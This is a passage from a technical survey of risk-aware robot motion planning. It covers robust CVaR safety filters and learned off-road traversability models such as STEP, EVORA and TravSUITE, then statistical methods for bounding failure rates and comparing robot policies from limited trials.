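The adversary in CVaR's dual form can only reweight the samples, so it cannot add outcomes they lack, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Distributionally robust CVaR also lets the adversary move the samples. It is the highest CVaR under any distribution within a distance ε of the data. The distance is usually the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If ε is 5 cm, the adversary could shift every predicted position by 5 cm, or a tenth of them by 50 cm.

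Safaoui and Summers (2023), in *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments*, use this measure to correct a planned path. For each obstacle and time step, their filter draws a straight line that the robot must not cross, and an MPC problem then finds the path closest to the original that respects all the lines. Because the cost is how far the obstacle intrudes across a line, it changes by at most 1 cm for every centimetre the obstacle moves. The adversary does best to spend the whole allowance on the worst fraction α of samples, shifting each by ε/α. Unless the obstacle's possible positions are tightly bounded,

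robust CVaR = CVaR + ε/α

In one of their examples, α is 0.2, the obstacle's position has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gap to the robot is 1.01. These lengths are in the simulation's own units, in which the robot has a radius of 0.3. The filter allows an average intrusion of 0.1 in the tail, and the formula gives approximately these required gaps:

| Radius ε | Required gap | Is the robot's planned position allowed? |
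|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain CVaR) | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.29 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | No |

The last column matches Safaoui and Summers' result. With a radius only twice the standard deviation, the robot rejects a position ten standard deviations from the obstacle.

They then simulated a head-on meeting, an overtaking manoeuvre and a crossing 300 times each, with ε = 0.05. The predictions assumed Gaussian errors, but the simulated errors had heavier tails. The worst overlap between robot and obstacle was about 0.45 with the filter based on the mean and 0.22 with the one based on plain CVaR. The robust filter had no collisions, but by the formula above it amounts to plain CVaR with an extra margin of 0.25. The experiment shows that a larger margin helped, but an engineer could have added it by hand.

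The formula could also save time. For three obstacles and ten time steps, the filter solves 30 robust problems per plan. With 500 samples, each problem took 2.6 ms in the solver, or 73 ms including the modelling software's overhead. Solving all 30 one after another would take 77 ms without the overhead and 2.2 s with it, compared with the 0.2 s between the simulated robot's actions.

*Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) relates the radius to the number of samples and the desired confidence, so that the true distribution lies within the radius with probability at least 1 − δ. Safaoui and Summers consider such theoretical radii usually too conservative, or the number of samples they require too large, and recommend tuning the radius in experiments instead. A tuned radius no longer has this probability guarantee. Even a theoretical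 radius accounts only for the limited number of samples from the predictor, and the predictor itself may be wrong.

Two other methods use the radius to account for errors in the predictor. *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control* (2021) places it around the predictions of a Gaussian process, a learned model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. *Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) adjusts the radius during the run, up to a fixed maximum, based on how well the model of an obstacle's behaviour has recently performed. The robot can then pass closer to a vehicle that moves as expected. Conformal prediction can also set such margins, using recorded prediction errors.

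### When no action meets the limit

Strict risk limits can rule out every useful action. Suppose a robot and a person, each 60 cm wide, meet in a corridor 2.4 m wide, with the person in the middle. If the robot keeps against the wall, it can pass with 30 cm to spare. This satisfies a margin of 16 cm but not the 31 cm that the union bound required, so under the larger margin the robot freezes. Among moving obstacles, even stopping may break the limit. The optimisation problem is then infeasible, meaning no action satisfies all its constraints, but the software must still send a command to the motors.

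When Safaoui and Summers' filter cannot find a valid plan, it falls back on the remaining actions of its last valid one. This happened once in a simulation with three obstacles, and the robot briefly left the permitted region but stayed clear of the obstacles. The fallback is reasonable, but the risk limit does not hold while the robot relies on it. Some MPC methods try to prevent this problem by requiring every plan to end in a state already known to be safe, so that the robot always has a safe state to go to. Akella and colleagues describe a method that builds the set of safe states from data.

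Another response is to raise α when the robot is stuck. Akella and colleagues' underground robots can do this when they find no acceptable path, and may then take a riskier path. This is sensible for a robot that would otherwise never finish, but it is less reassuring in a crowd, where the limit tends to become infeasible when the danger is greatest.

### Learning how much risk to accept

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to set the risk limit. For each decision, the network outputs a proposed action and, for each nearby obstacle, a tail level and an extra safety distance. A CVaR barrier filter then computes the smallest correction to the action needed to meet these limits. The filter is differentiable, so training can calculate how a small change in any of the network's outputs would change the corrected action. The network therefore learns from the consequences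 of the corrected action, which is the one the robot takes.

The filter has to be fast, so it avoids sampling. It models each obstacle's motion as a mixture of three Gaussians, one each for continuing forward, swerving left and swerving right. CVaR has a simple formula for a single Gaussian, and the filter requires the barrier condition to hold for each Gaussian separately. This is stricter than applying the condition to the mixture, but it gives linear constraints and therefore a quadratic program.

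Wang and colleagues tested the method in 500 simulated episodes with 20 moving obstacles in a 12 m by 12 m area:

| Method | Success | Collisions | Time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter without uncertainty | 57.0% | 43.0% | 6.60 s |
| CVaR filter, fixed α | 54.6% | 45.4% | 6.63 s |
| CVaR filter, α relaxed by a hand-written rule | 52.0% | 48.0% | 6.52 s |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 41.8% | 6.17 s |
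| The same, with a CVaR filter added after training | 65.0% | 35.0% | 6.78 s |
| BarrierNet (trained with a filter that ignores uncertainty) | 83.2% | 16.2% | 6.51 s |
| *DiffCVaR* | 97.0% | 2.6% | 6.86 s |

Without learning, using CVaR was no better than ignoring uncertainty, and relaxing α by rule did not help. Wang and colleagues attribute the optimisation-based methods' poor results to infeasible problems, which left the robot without an evasive action. Training with the filter in place made a much larger difference than adding a filter after training.

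Their second experiment, which removed parts of *DiffCVaR*, gives a clearer idea of what the learned tail level contributed:

| Version | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tail levels and safety distance | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Learned safety distance only | 92.0% | 7.6% |
| Learned tail levels only | 85.4% | 14.0% |
| Both fixed | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| No filter | 80.4% | 19.6% |

Learning the tail levels raised success by only 0.6 percentage points on its own, but by 5 points when the network also learned the safety distance. The version without a filter succeeded 80.4% of the time, against 58.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning in the first table. That version used *DiffCVaR*'s more elaborate network for interpreting the crowd, so part of *DiffCVaR*'s lead is unrelated to risk.

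It is unclear how much the safety measures increased travel time, but they may have more than doubled it. The full method took 6.86 s in the first experiment but 14.42 s in the second, with the same success and collision rates, compared with 6.36 s without the filter. Results under harder conditions are closer to the longer time. With 30 obstacles, the method succeeded in 88.2% of episodes and took 16.25 s on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in 42.4% and took 5.85 s.

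*DiffCVaR* also provides a guarantee for a whole run. To keep the total risk within 5% over 50 steps, the tail levels for all obstacles must add up to at most 0.103% at each step, almost the same as under the union bound. In the tests they added up to 50%, which makes the guaranteed probability of a safe run lasting 69 steps (6.9 s) practically zero. The filter also received the true distribution of obstacle motion from the simulator, considered only the three nearest obstacles, and could exceed its limits when the problem was infeasible. The 97% success rate is thus a measurement from simulation and does not follow from the guarantee. Enforcing 0.103% per step would make the guarantee meaningful, but in a crowd this dense the filter would probably fail to find an acceptable action much more often.

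## Learned terrain models and off-road navigation

Away from roads and buildings, the ground is often the main danger. A robot may fall into a hole, tip over on a slope or get stuck in a bush. It has to judge these risks from a distance with imperfect sensors. STEP (Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning) calculates the risks from the measured shape of the ground. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) described the first version, and Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) described a later one in a longer paper, also titled *STEP*. EVORA (Evidential Off-Road Autonomy) learns from earlier driving how well the robot moves on different kinds of ground.

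### From laser scans to a risk map

STEP relies mainly on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It turns the measurements into a map of risk in five steps:

1. Merge the scans from a fixed period into one cloud of points, correcting for the robot's own motion.
2. Separate points on the ground from points on walls, ceilings and obstacles.
3. Divide the ground into a grid and estimate the height of each cell, with a variance that is larger where there are few measurements.
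4. Give each cell a cost for each hazard, such as collisions, steps, slopes, slippery surfaces and holes. Each cost has a mean and a variance.
5. Combine these costs and calculate the CVaR for the cell.

Holes are hard to distinguish from areas the laser has not yet reached, because neither returns laser pulses. A robot entering a new room around a corner can therefore detect holes that are not there. STEP marks a gap in the laser data as a hole only if the robot has had a clear view of it from several positions. If the surrounding ground reflects the laser weakly, as mud and water do, STEP treats the gap as deep water.

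To combine the hazards, STEP assumes that their costs are independent and Gaussian. Their weighted average is then also Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and its CVaR has a simple formula:

CVaR = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / α

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The multiplier of σ is 0.20 at α = 0.9, 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 1.75 at α = 0.1. Both papers use α to mean 1 − α in the notation here, so their cautious setting of α = 0.95 is a tail level of 0.05.

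Suppose two cells have the same mean cost of 0.2, but the robot has seen one of them much better than the other:

| Cell | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well observed (σ = 0.02) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Poorly observed (σ = 0.2) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

On STEP's published maps, a cell counts as risky above 0.5, so only the poorly observed cell qualifies, and only at the most cautious setting. Much of the variance comes from measurement errors and gaps, which shrink as the robot gets closer. The robot can avoid the cell while still far away and cross it later if a better view shows it is safe.

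### From the map to a path

STEP plans in two stages. A* search first looks for a long path across the grid that minimises the sum of the cells' CVaRs plus a small distance penalty. This objective is a form of nested risk. MPC then plans a short trajectory that follows the path and respects the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and tilt, treating cells above a maximum CVaR as obstacles.

The MPC problem has many local solutions, so STEP starts from a library of candidate trajectories that can include the previous plan, a braking manoeuvre, U-turns and random variations. It picks the candidate with the lowest objective value and refines it by solving a series of quadratic programs. The limits on risk and tilt are soft, so the optimiser may exceed them at a penalty. If refinement fails, the robot uses the collision-free trajectory with the lowest objective value in the library, and if there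 is none, it brakes as hard as it can.

Two of the published formulas need correcting before use. One limits the robot's speed to a multiple of the risk, which would let it drive faster where the risk is higher, although the stated aim is to slow it down. The other is STEP's estimate of the remaining penalty in its A* search. A* is sure to find the path with the lowest total penalty only if this estimate is never too high. STEP squares the whole remaining distance for the estimate, but adds up the squares of the individual steps for the path itself. For ten steps of 1 m in a straight line, the estimate is ten times the actual distance penalty. Using unsquared distances in both places would fix the overestimate.

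### STEP in simulation and underground

Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations with random maps and a goal 8 m away. With α = 0.95, where the risk measure is close to the mean, the robot usually took shorter paths. With α = 0.05, it made long detours through safer cells. The simulations assumed perfect localisation and path tracking. The researchers measured risk values along each path but not accidents, so the results show that α changes the route as intended, but not how many failures it prevents.

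The first field tests took place in an abandoned subway and a lava tube. A wheeled Clearpath Husky explored two levels of the subway, an area of about 200 m by 100 m. In the lava tube, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot walked 420 m in 24 minutes and reached every assigned goal. Mapping and planning used about one core of an Intel i7 processor. An earlier system without uncertainty estimates had often switched back and forth between plans because sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear. Fan and colleagues report that STEP planned more efficiently and safely, but they give no figures for the comparison.

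Dixit and colleagues then used STEP in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. The course included corridors five feet wide, a staircase that wheeled robots could fall down, a cave opening so low that a person would have to crawl, and loose rock. They report that the robot planned safe paths through all these sections. They do not report the number of attempts, collisions or human interventions, so the results show that STEP can work in such places but not how often it fails.

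The 2023 version also has recovery behaviours for situations that the planners do not handle:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| A wheeled robot tilts too far | It backs up slowly along the path it came by |
| The robot does not move when commanded | It wiggles its wheels as if driving a figure of eight; if that fails, the mission ends |
| The robot is trapped in a high-risk area | It picks a nearby safe goal and accepts more risk until it finds a way out |
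| A legged robot is likely to slip | It crawls with three feet on the ground |

In one test, Dixit and colleagues forced a Husky into a dangerous tilt on a pile of rubble, and it recovered. They acknowledge that STEP cannot predict falling debris or rubble that moves under the robot, and that it assesses the ground the same way at every speed.

### Correlated hazards and heavy tails

STEP's formula is fast because it needs only a mean and a variance for each hazard, but its assumptions are unlikely to hold. If the robot misjudges its own position, the estimated ground height is wrong too, and this can affect the costs of steps, slopes and collisions all at once. Suppose a cell has five equally weighted hazards, each with a mean cost of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At α = 0.1, the CVaR depends on how strongly they are correlated:

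| Correlation between hazards | σ of the average | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (STEP's assumption) | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

STEP would rate this cell as moderately risky, although a correlation of 0.5 already puts it above 0.5.

STEP can underestimate the risk of a single cell but exaggerate how risk builds up over a long path. It adds up the CVaRs of the cells, and because CVaR is subadditive, this sum is never lower than the CVaR of the path's total cost, however the cells are correlated.

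The Gaussian assumption can cause errors in both directions too. Suppose a cell costs 1 if it contains a hidden hole and 0 otherwise:

| Chance of a hole | α | True CVaR | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The formula is least accurate when α is close to the probability of the hole, which is when an engineer most needs it. Lowering α to protect against rare hazards therefore makes the result depend more on the Gaussian assumption.

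A simple safeguard is to use the upper bound on CVaR that holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which is μ + σ√((1 − α)/α). At α = 0.1, this raises the multiplier on σ from 1.75 to 3, and it gives exactly 1.00 for the cell with a 10% chance of a hole. The bound takes no extra computing time, but it makes the robot more cautious everywhere and still requires the right σ. STEP already has some protection because it marks cells with obstacles or excessive steps as impassable whatever their CVaR, so the weakness mainly concerns hazards that the sensors have not clearly detected.

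### Sampling whole surfaces

*ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) models neighbouring cells jointly rather than treating them as independent. It fits a Gaussian process to the lidar points, which gives a probability distribution over entire ground surfaces. It then samples many surfaces from this distribution and calculates the slope, roughness, step height and cost on each one. Near a cliff whose far side the robot cannot see, the average surface may be flat even though many of the possible surfaces are steep, so a planner that uses only the average would not detect the danger.

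They tested this with a simulated Husky on two routes past a cliff, ten times each. Apart from how they scored the terrain, all four methods used the same planner:

| Terrain cost | Success, first route | Success, second route |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the average surface | 20% | 0% |
| Mean cost over sampled surfaces | 80% | 0% |
| Mean + 0.842 standard deviations | 80% | 20% |
| Mean + 1.645 standard deviations | 90% | 90% |

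Sampling surfaces accounted for most of the improvement on the first route, but only the most cautious setting worked reliably on the second. Every version in the table always reached the goal on a simulated mountain that the robot could see well, so caution about the map helped only where the map was uncertain.

Zuo and colleagues use a multiplier of 1.645 to represent 95% confidence. This is correct for a Gaussian cost, but they note that their cost is generally not Gaussian. They could calculate CVaR directly from the costs they already have for each sampled surface. They did not compare their method with STEP, so their experiment supports the criticism of treating cells as independent but does not show how much worse STEP would perform.

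*Occlusion-Aware, Quasi-Static, Stability-Oriented Trajectory Planning on Uneven Terrain* (2026) objects instead that STEP assigns risk to locations on a map, although the danger depends on how the vehicle sits there and where each wheel touches the ground. A ridge that passes safely between the wheels on one approach may tip the vehicle on another. STEP limits the robot's predicted tilt, but it does not account for how map errors change that tilt.

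The shape of the ground also does not show whether it is firm. STEP can roughly distinguish mud from other ground because mud reflects laser light weakly, but the method of Zuo and colleagues uses shape alone. In one of their outdoor trials, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil and began to drive up it. A supervisor stopped the robot because the soil offered too little grip.

### Learning traction from driving

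*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) measures grip directly as traction, the ratio of a robot's actual speed to its commanded speed, with separate values for moving forward and turning. A robot commanded to drive at 1 m/s that reaches only 0.6 m/s has a forward traction of 0.6. The robot can record these values while a person drives it, so nobody has to label the terrain as easy or difficult. In one forest, ten minutes of driving produced enough data for a training set.

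A neural network predicts traction from the terrain's height and type, such as grass, dirt or bushes. It predicts a histogram instead of a single value because two bushes can look alike even though one bends and the other stops the robot. Averaging the two outcomes may give a moderate slowdown that never happens.

The usual training loss for histograms, cross-entropy, ignores the order of the bins. If the true traction is 0.9, it penalises a confident prediction of 0.8 as much as one of 0.1. Cai and colleagues add a loss based on the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance), which penalises the prediction of 0.1 more. In simulated navigation with enough training data, robots trained with both losses reached their goals sooner than those trained with either one alone.

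### Recognising unfamiliar ground

The histograms represent aleatoric uncertainty and are reliable only on ground similar to the training data. To detect unfamiliar ground, a second network estimates how common each patch's features were in the training data. EVORA converts this estimate into a score that is 0 for the least common training patch and 1 for the most common. The planner penalises patches that score below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0, it penalises only patches whose features are less common than those of any training patch.

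On unfamiliar ground, EVORA also shifts its predicted traction histogram towards a flat one, but without the separate penalty, this would not keep the robot away. If every traction from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the lowest 90% average 0.45, so at α = 0.9 the planner would treat an unfamiliar ledge as ground that roughly halves the robot's speed.

Cai and colleagues trained EVORA on data from one forest and simulated navigation in another. Avoiding unfamiliar ground raised the success rate by up to 30%, though stricter thresholds made trips longer. In an outdoor test without a penalty for unfamiliar ground, people had to steer a Spot robot out of dead ends. With the penalty, the robot completed six trips without help. The unfamiliarity score still depends on the software that labels terrain in camera images, and Cai and colleagues warn that the whole system may fail if lighting or seasons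 make the ground look too different.

### Planning with pessimistic traction

Once the robot has a histogram for every patch, it can plan in two ways. The direct way is to compute the CVaR of the cost, which here is mainly travel time. The planner samples 1,024 maps, each with one possible traction value per cell, and simulates every candidate action sequence on every map. With 1,024 candidate sequences, each plan takes about a million simulations.

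EVORA's faster method applies CVaR to the traction instead. It replaces each cell's histogram with the average of the lowest fraction α of its traction values, then simulates each candidate once on the resulting map. On the same computer, it produced over 50 plans per second, compared with 15 for the direct method.

The two methods do not generally give the same answer. Suppose a robot has to cross 10 m of grass at a commanded speed of 1 m/s. The traction is 0.9 with probability 80% and 0.3 with probability 20%. It may be the same all the way across, or it may vary independently from one metre to the next:

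| Traction | α | CVaR of travel time | Time predicted by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all 10 m | 0.4 | 22.2 s | 16.7 s |
| Same for all 10 m | 0.1 | 33.3 s | 33.3 s |
| Independent for each metre | 0.4 | 18.2 s | 16.7 s |
| Independent for each metre | 0.1 | 20.9 s | 33.3 s |

At α = 0.4, the shortcut underestimates crossing time because it averages traction before converting it to time, and crossing time rises disproportionately when traction is very low. If the lower value were 0 instead of 0.3, the robot would have a 20% chance of getting stuck, but the shortcut would predict a crossing time of 22 seconds. At α = 0.1, the shortcut overestimates crossing time on varied ground because it assumes bad traction on every metre.

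A more serious problem arises when high traction is the more dangerous case. Suppose a planner is evaluating a command to move a robot 2 m towards a drop that is 1.5 m away. With a pessimistic traction of 0.5, the simulated robot stops after 1 m and the command looks safe. With full traction, the real robot goes over the edge. The shortcut of using pessimistic traction suits tasks where the aim is to reach a goal quickly, because poor traction usually causes delay. Cai and colleagues say this relationship may not hold for more complicated robots or other tasks.

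### How much caution helped

Cai and colleagues compared the planners on 40 simulated maps of dirt and vegetation, with five random draws of traction for each. At α = 0.4, the shortcut did about as well as the direct method or better in success rate and travel time. Both methods did better than planners that assumed average traction or no slip.

On the hardest maps, with 70% vegetation in the central zone, the success rates of both CVaR planners levelled off and then fell as α decreased and the planners became more cautious. The shortcut failed because its simulated robot barely moved. Each simulation covers 10 seconds. At a commanded speed of 3 m/s, the robot travels 30 m with full traction but only 3 m with a traction of 0.1, which was too short for the planner to find a way around obstacles. The direct method did worse because a smaller tail is harder to estimate from samples.

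A simpler planner had the highest success rate on these maps. It assumed perfect traction but heavily penalized entering vegetation, so it always went around. The CVaR planners were faster at success rates below 90%, which may suit an urgent mission. When an engineer already knows which terrain to avoid, a simple penalty can be more reliable than CVaR planning, and Cai and colleagues recommend combining them.

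The trials with real robots covered only mild caution:

| Robot and task | Trials per setting | Best setting of the shortcut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, two laps of an indoor course with turf and artificial trees | 5 | α = 0.8 | Fastest, with no failures |
| Spot, outdoors in grass and bushes | 6 | α = 0.9 | Fastest, with no failures |

These settings give values close to the mean. For the grass in the example above, the mean traction is 0.78, and the CVaR at α = 0.8 is 0.75. Even so, the car drove differently. With α = 1, it did not allow for weak steering and turned too late into a shortcut through the vegetation, while at lower values it took a wider turn and got through. The direct method usually took the detour and often stopped near obstacles when α was below 1. Because the onboard computers were slower, the direct method had to use 400 sampled maps for the car and 200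 for Spot, so the comparison only shows which method worked better on that hardware.

Five or six trials can show that a method works, but they provide little information about rare failures. A car with a 20% chance of failing in each race would still finish five races in a row about a third of the time.

### A full-size vehicle in the snow

Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, applied similar ideas to a full-size all-terrain vehicle. Their network learns from about four hours of expert driving by looking for terrain costs that would give the expert's routes the lowest total cost. Like EVORA, it predicts histograms, but of cost and safe speed instead of traction. The vehicle takes the CVaR of the cost in each cell and adjusts α as it drives, becoming more cautious at high speed and less cautious when it makes little progress.

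They tested four versions on a snowy course of about 1.4 km and appear to have run each one once:

| Version | Collisions | Interventions, including collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs with CVaR | 0 | 1 | 4.49 m/s |
| Learned costs without CVaR | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Hand-designed cost formula | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Smaller network that does not fill in unseen terrain | 1 | 4 | 4.33 m/s |

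The first two rows isolate the effect of CVaR. The version with CVaR had no collisions, compared with two without it, and its average speed was about 6% lower. With one run per version, these differences could easily be chance. The abstract claims 80% fewer navigation errors, but attributes the improvement to risk estimation and filling in unseen terrain together.

The difference was clearest at a group of traffic cones, which did not appear in the training data. The vehicle planned a path straight through them without CVaR but went around them into the grass with it, because the network's histogram for the cones was wide enough to raise their cost. The histogram could have been too narrow, since a network can also be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar object, and this system has no separate check like EVORA's. RACER, the small car that learned to drive fast off-road, dealt with the same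 problem by training several critics and comparing their predictions. Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary and say that a more principled one may do better on unfamiliar terrain. They did not test their system against EVORA or STEP, so it is unclear whether it is safer than either.

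## Bounding a failure rate from trials

The all-terrain vehicle that planned with CVaR completed its one run through the snow without a collision. That result alone shows, with 95% confidence, only that the vehicle collides on at most 95% of such runs. More runs without a collision would lower this upper bound. Calculating the bound takes no model of the robot or its surroundings, but it does require a fixed policy, a clear definition of failure, and independent trials under the conditions of interest.

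### When every trial succeeds

Let p be the probability that the policy fails in one trial. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. Setting it equal to the error probability δ and solving for p gives the upper bound

p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the true p is above this value, n clean trials have a probability below δ, so the experimenter makes a false claim with probability at most δ. At 95% confidence the bound is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics, give the 95% bounds for 20 and 50 trials. The same formulas supply the rest of the table:

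| Clean trials | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence | Chance that a robot with a 1% failure rate has a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 20.6% | 82% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 8.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% | 37% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.15% | Almost zero |

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 50 hours at one minute each. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 1.5 times as many trials, while lowering the bound to 0.01% takes ten times as many.

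*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) shows that a short test can reveal little about rare failures. To pass its 100-episode exam, a robot skill needed at least 95 successes and no safety aborts. Twelve development campaigns reached 95 successes, but five failed the exam because of one to four aborts. One of the seven skills that passed later aborted in use. A skill that aborts 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 episodes without an abort. After 100 abort-free episodes, the paper's upper bound on the abort rate is 3.6%. A one-sided bound would be 3.0%, but the paper uses a two-sided interval, which leaves only half of δ for the upper end.

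Good robots will also often fail at least once in a long test. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, would fail at least once in 2,995 trials about 78% of the time. A developer who plans to rely on a test with no failures therefore needs a robot with a true failure rate well below the one claimed.

Even a failure rate of 0.1% per mission may be too high for a fleet. A hundred robots that each complete ten missions a day run 1,000 missions daily. At this rate, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 missions is 63%, the same as for the 1,000 planning steps in the MPC example. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a rate of about 0.005% per mission, and demonstrating a rate that low at 95% confidence would take about 58,000 trials without a failure.

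### When some trials fail

The Clopper-Pearson method extends the same reasoning to k failures in n trials. Its upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With k = 0, this is the zero-failure rule. For a two-sided interval, the experimenter uses δ/2 at each end. If the 500 real trials by He and colleagues were independent, their roughly 40 collisions give a 95% interval of 5.8% to 10.7% for the collision rate and a one-sided upper bound of 10.3%.

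*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) uses a tighter version of the Clopper-Pearson bound that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. After 20 clean trials, a draw of 0.5 lowers the bound from 13.9% to 10.9%. The confidence is exactly 95%, whereas Clopper-Pearson's is usually higher. However, two laboratories with identical results will report different bounds because their draws differ. A clean record also has a 5% chance of giving a bound of zero, which is not a defensible safety claim, so Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for that purpose.

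Neither method applies when a trial has a graded score, such as the fraction of a task left undone. Hoeffding's inequality covers any cost Z between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E[Z] ≤ (average cost in n trials) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

It also holds for failures scored as 0 or 1, which allows a direct comparison at 95% confidence:

| Result | Clopper-Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
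|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 20 | 13.9% | 27.4% |
| 0 failures in 50 | 5.8% | 17.3% |
| 40 failures in 500 | 10.3% | 13.5% |
| 0 failures in 2,995 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Hoeffding's margin depends only on n and δ, so it must be wide enough for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half 1. A robot that rarely fails has far less variable scores, which makes the margin much wider than necessary. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% with this bound would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure. Newer methods adapt to the variation in the data and give tighter bounds for graded scores. All of these methods bound an average, and bounding the size of the worst losses requires further tools.

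### Stopping when the results look good

The bounds so far assume that the experimenter fixes the number of trials in advance. Suppose the experimenter instead wants to claim a failure rate of at most 10%, recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after every trial, and stops as soon as it falls to 10% or below. This can first happen after 29 trials with no failures, then after 46 trials with one failure, 61 with two, 76 with three, 89 with four and 103 with five. A robot with a true rate just above 10% passes at one of these six points about 12% of the time, so the error probability is more than twice the nominal 5%. Continuing past 103 trials would raise it further. If the true rate is exactly 10% and the number of trials is unlimited, the bound is certain to fall to 10% or below eventually.

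A simple repair is to divide δ among the planned checks. With six checks at 0.05/6 each, the first chance comes after 46 clean trials instead of 29. Another is to treat the test as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the robot fails at least 10% of the time:

1. Start with an evidence score of 1.
2. After each success, multiply the score by 0.98/0.90, about 1.09.
3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.
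4. Stop and reject the hypothesis if the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

Each factor is the probability of the trial's outcome at a hoped-for failure rate of 2%, divided by its probability at the limit of 10%. If the true rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. The experimenter is then like a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game, who has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning 1 euro into 20. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the experimenter looks at the score. The test needs 36 clean trials instead of 29, and about 19 more successes for each failure. If the hoped-for rate is a poor guess, the test takes longer but remains valid.

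### Comparing two policies

Most robotics experiments are meant to show which of two policies is better, but this usually takes more trials than researchers run. Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% error probability. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) examined 113 papers on robot hands. Of the 89 with real-robot experiments, 19 did not report the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common number was ten.

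Matched trials are more efficient. The experimenter runs both policies from the same starting conditions and looks only at the pairs in which one succeeded and the other failed. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, but this assumes the policies disagree in 30% of pairs, a figure not found in the literature. His proposed protocol, which nobody has yet run, would need 942 real rollouts to compare two policies on three tasks, including tests on unseen objects.

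Sequential tests can save many of these trials when the difference is large. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) presents one called STEP, unrelated to the off-road planner of that name. The experimenter sets a maximum number of trials, and the method spreads the error probability evenly over them. Before testing starts, it computes which combinations of success counts justify stopping at each point.

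| Comparison | Success rates | Trials run per policy | Trials STEP needed per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after shorter and longer training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19–23 |
| Cleaning a spill, with unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8–13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two published policies | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Stacking cubes in simulation | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

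The ranges come from setting the maximum at 50, 200 or 500 trials, so allowing a longer test added few trials when the answer was clear. For the carrot task, the paper estimates that a confident decision would require allowing up to 500 trials per policy. The paper's headline saving of up to 32% in trials is relative to other sequential tests. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, while two earlier tests needed 554 and 578.

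Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the betting approach to graded scores. Their test, N-SCORE, multiplies the evidence by 1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀) after each pair of trials, where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies and ξ is the size of the bet. They applied it to existing data on ten manipulation tasks, five in simulation and five on hardware:

| Test | Scoring | Hardware trials (of 500) | Simulated trials (of 2,000) |
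|---|---|---|---|
| STEP | Success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE | Partial credit | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, an earlier betting method | Partial credit | 260 | 604 |

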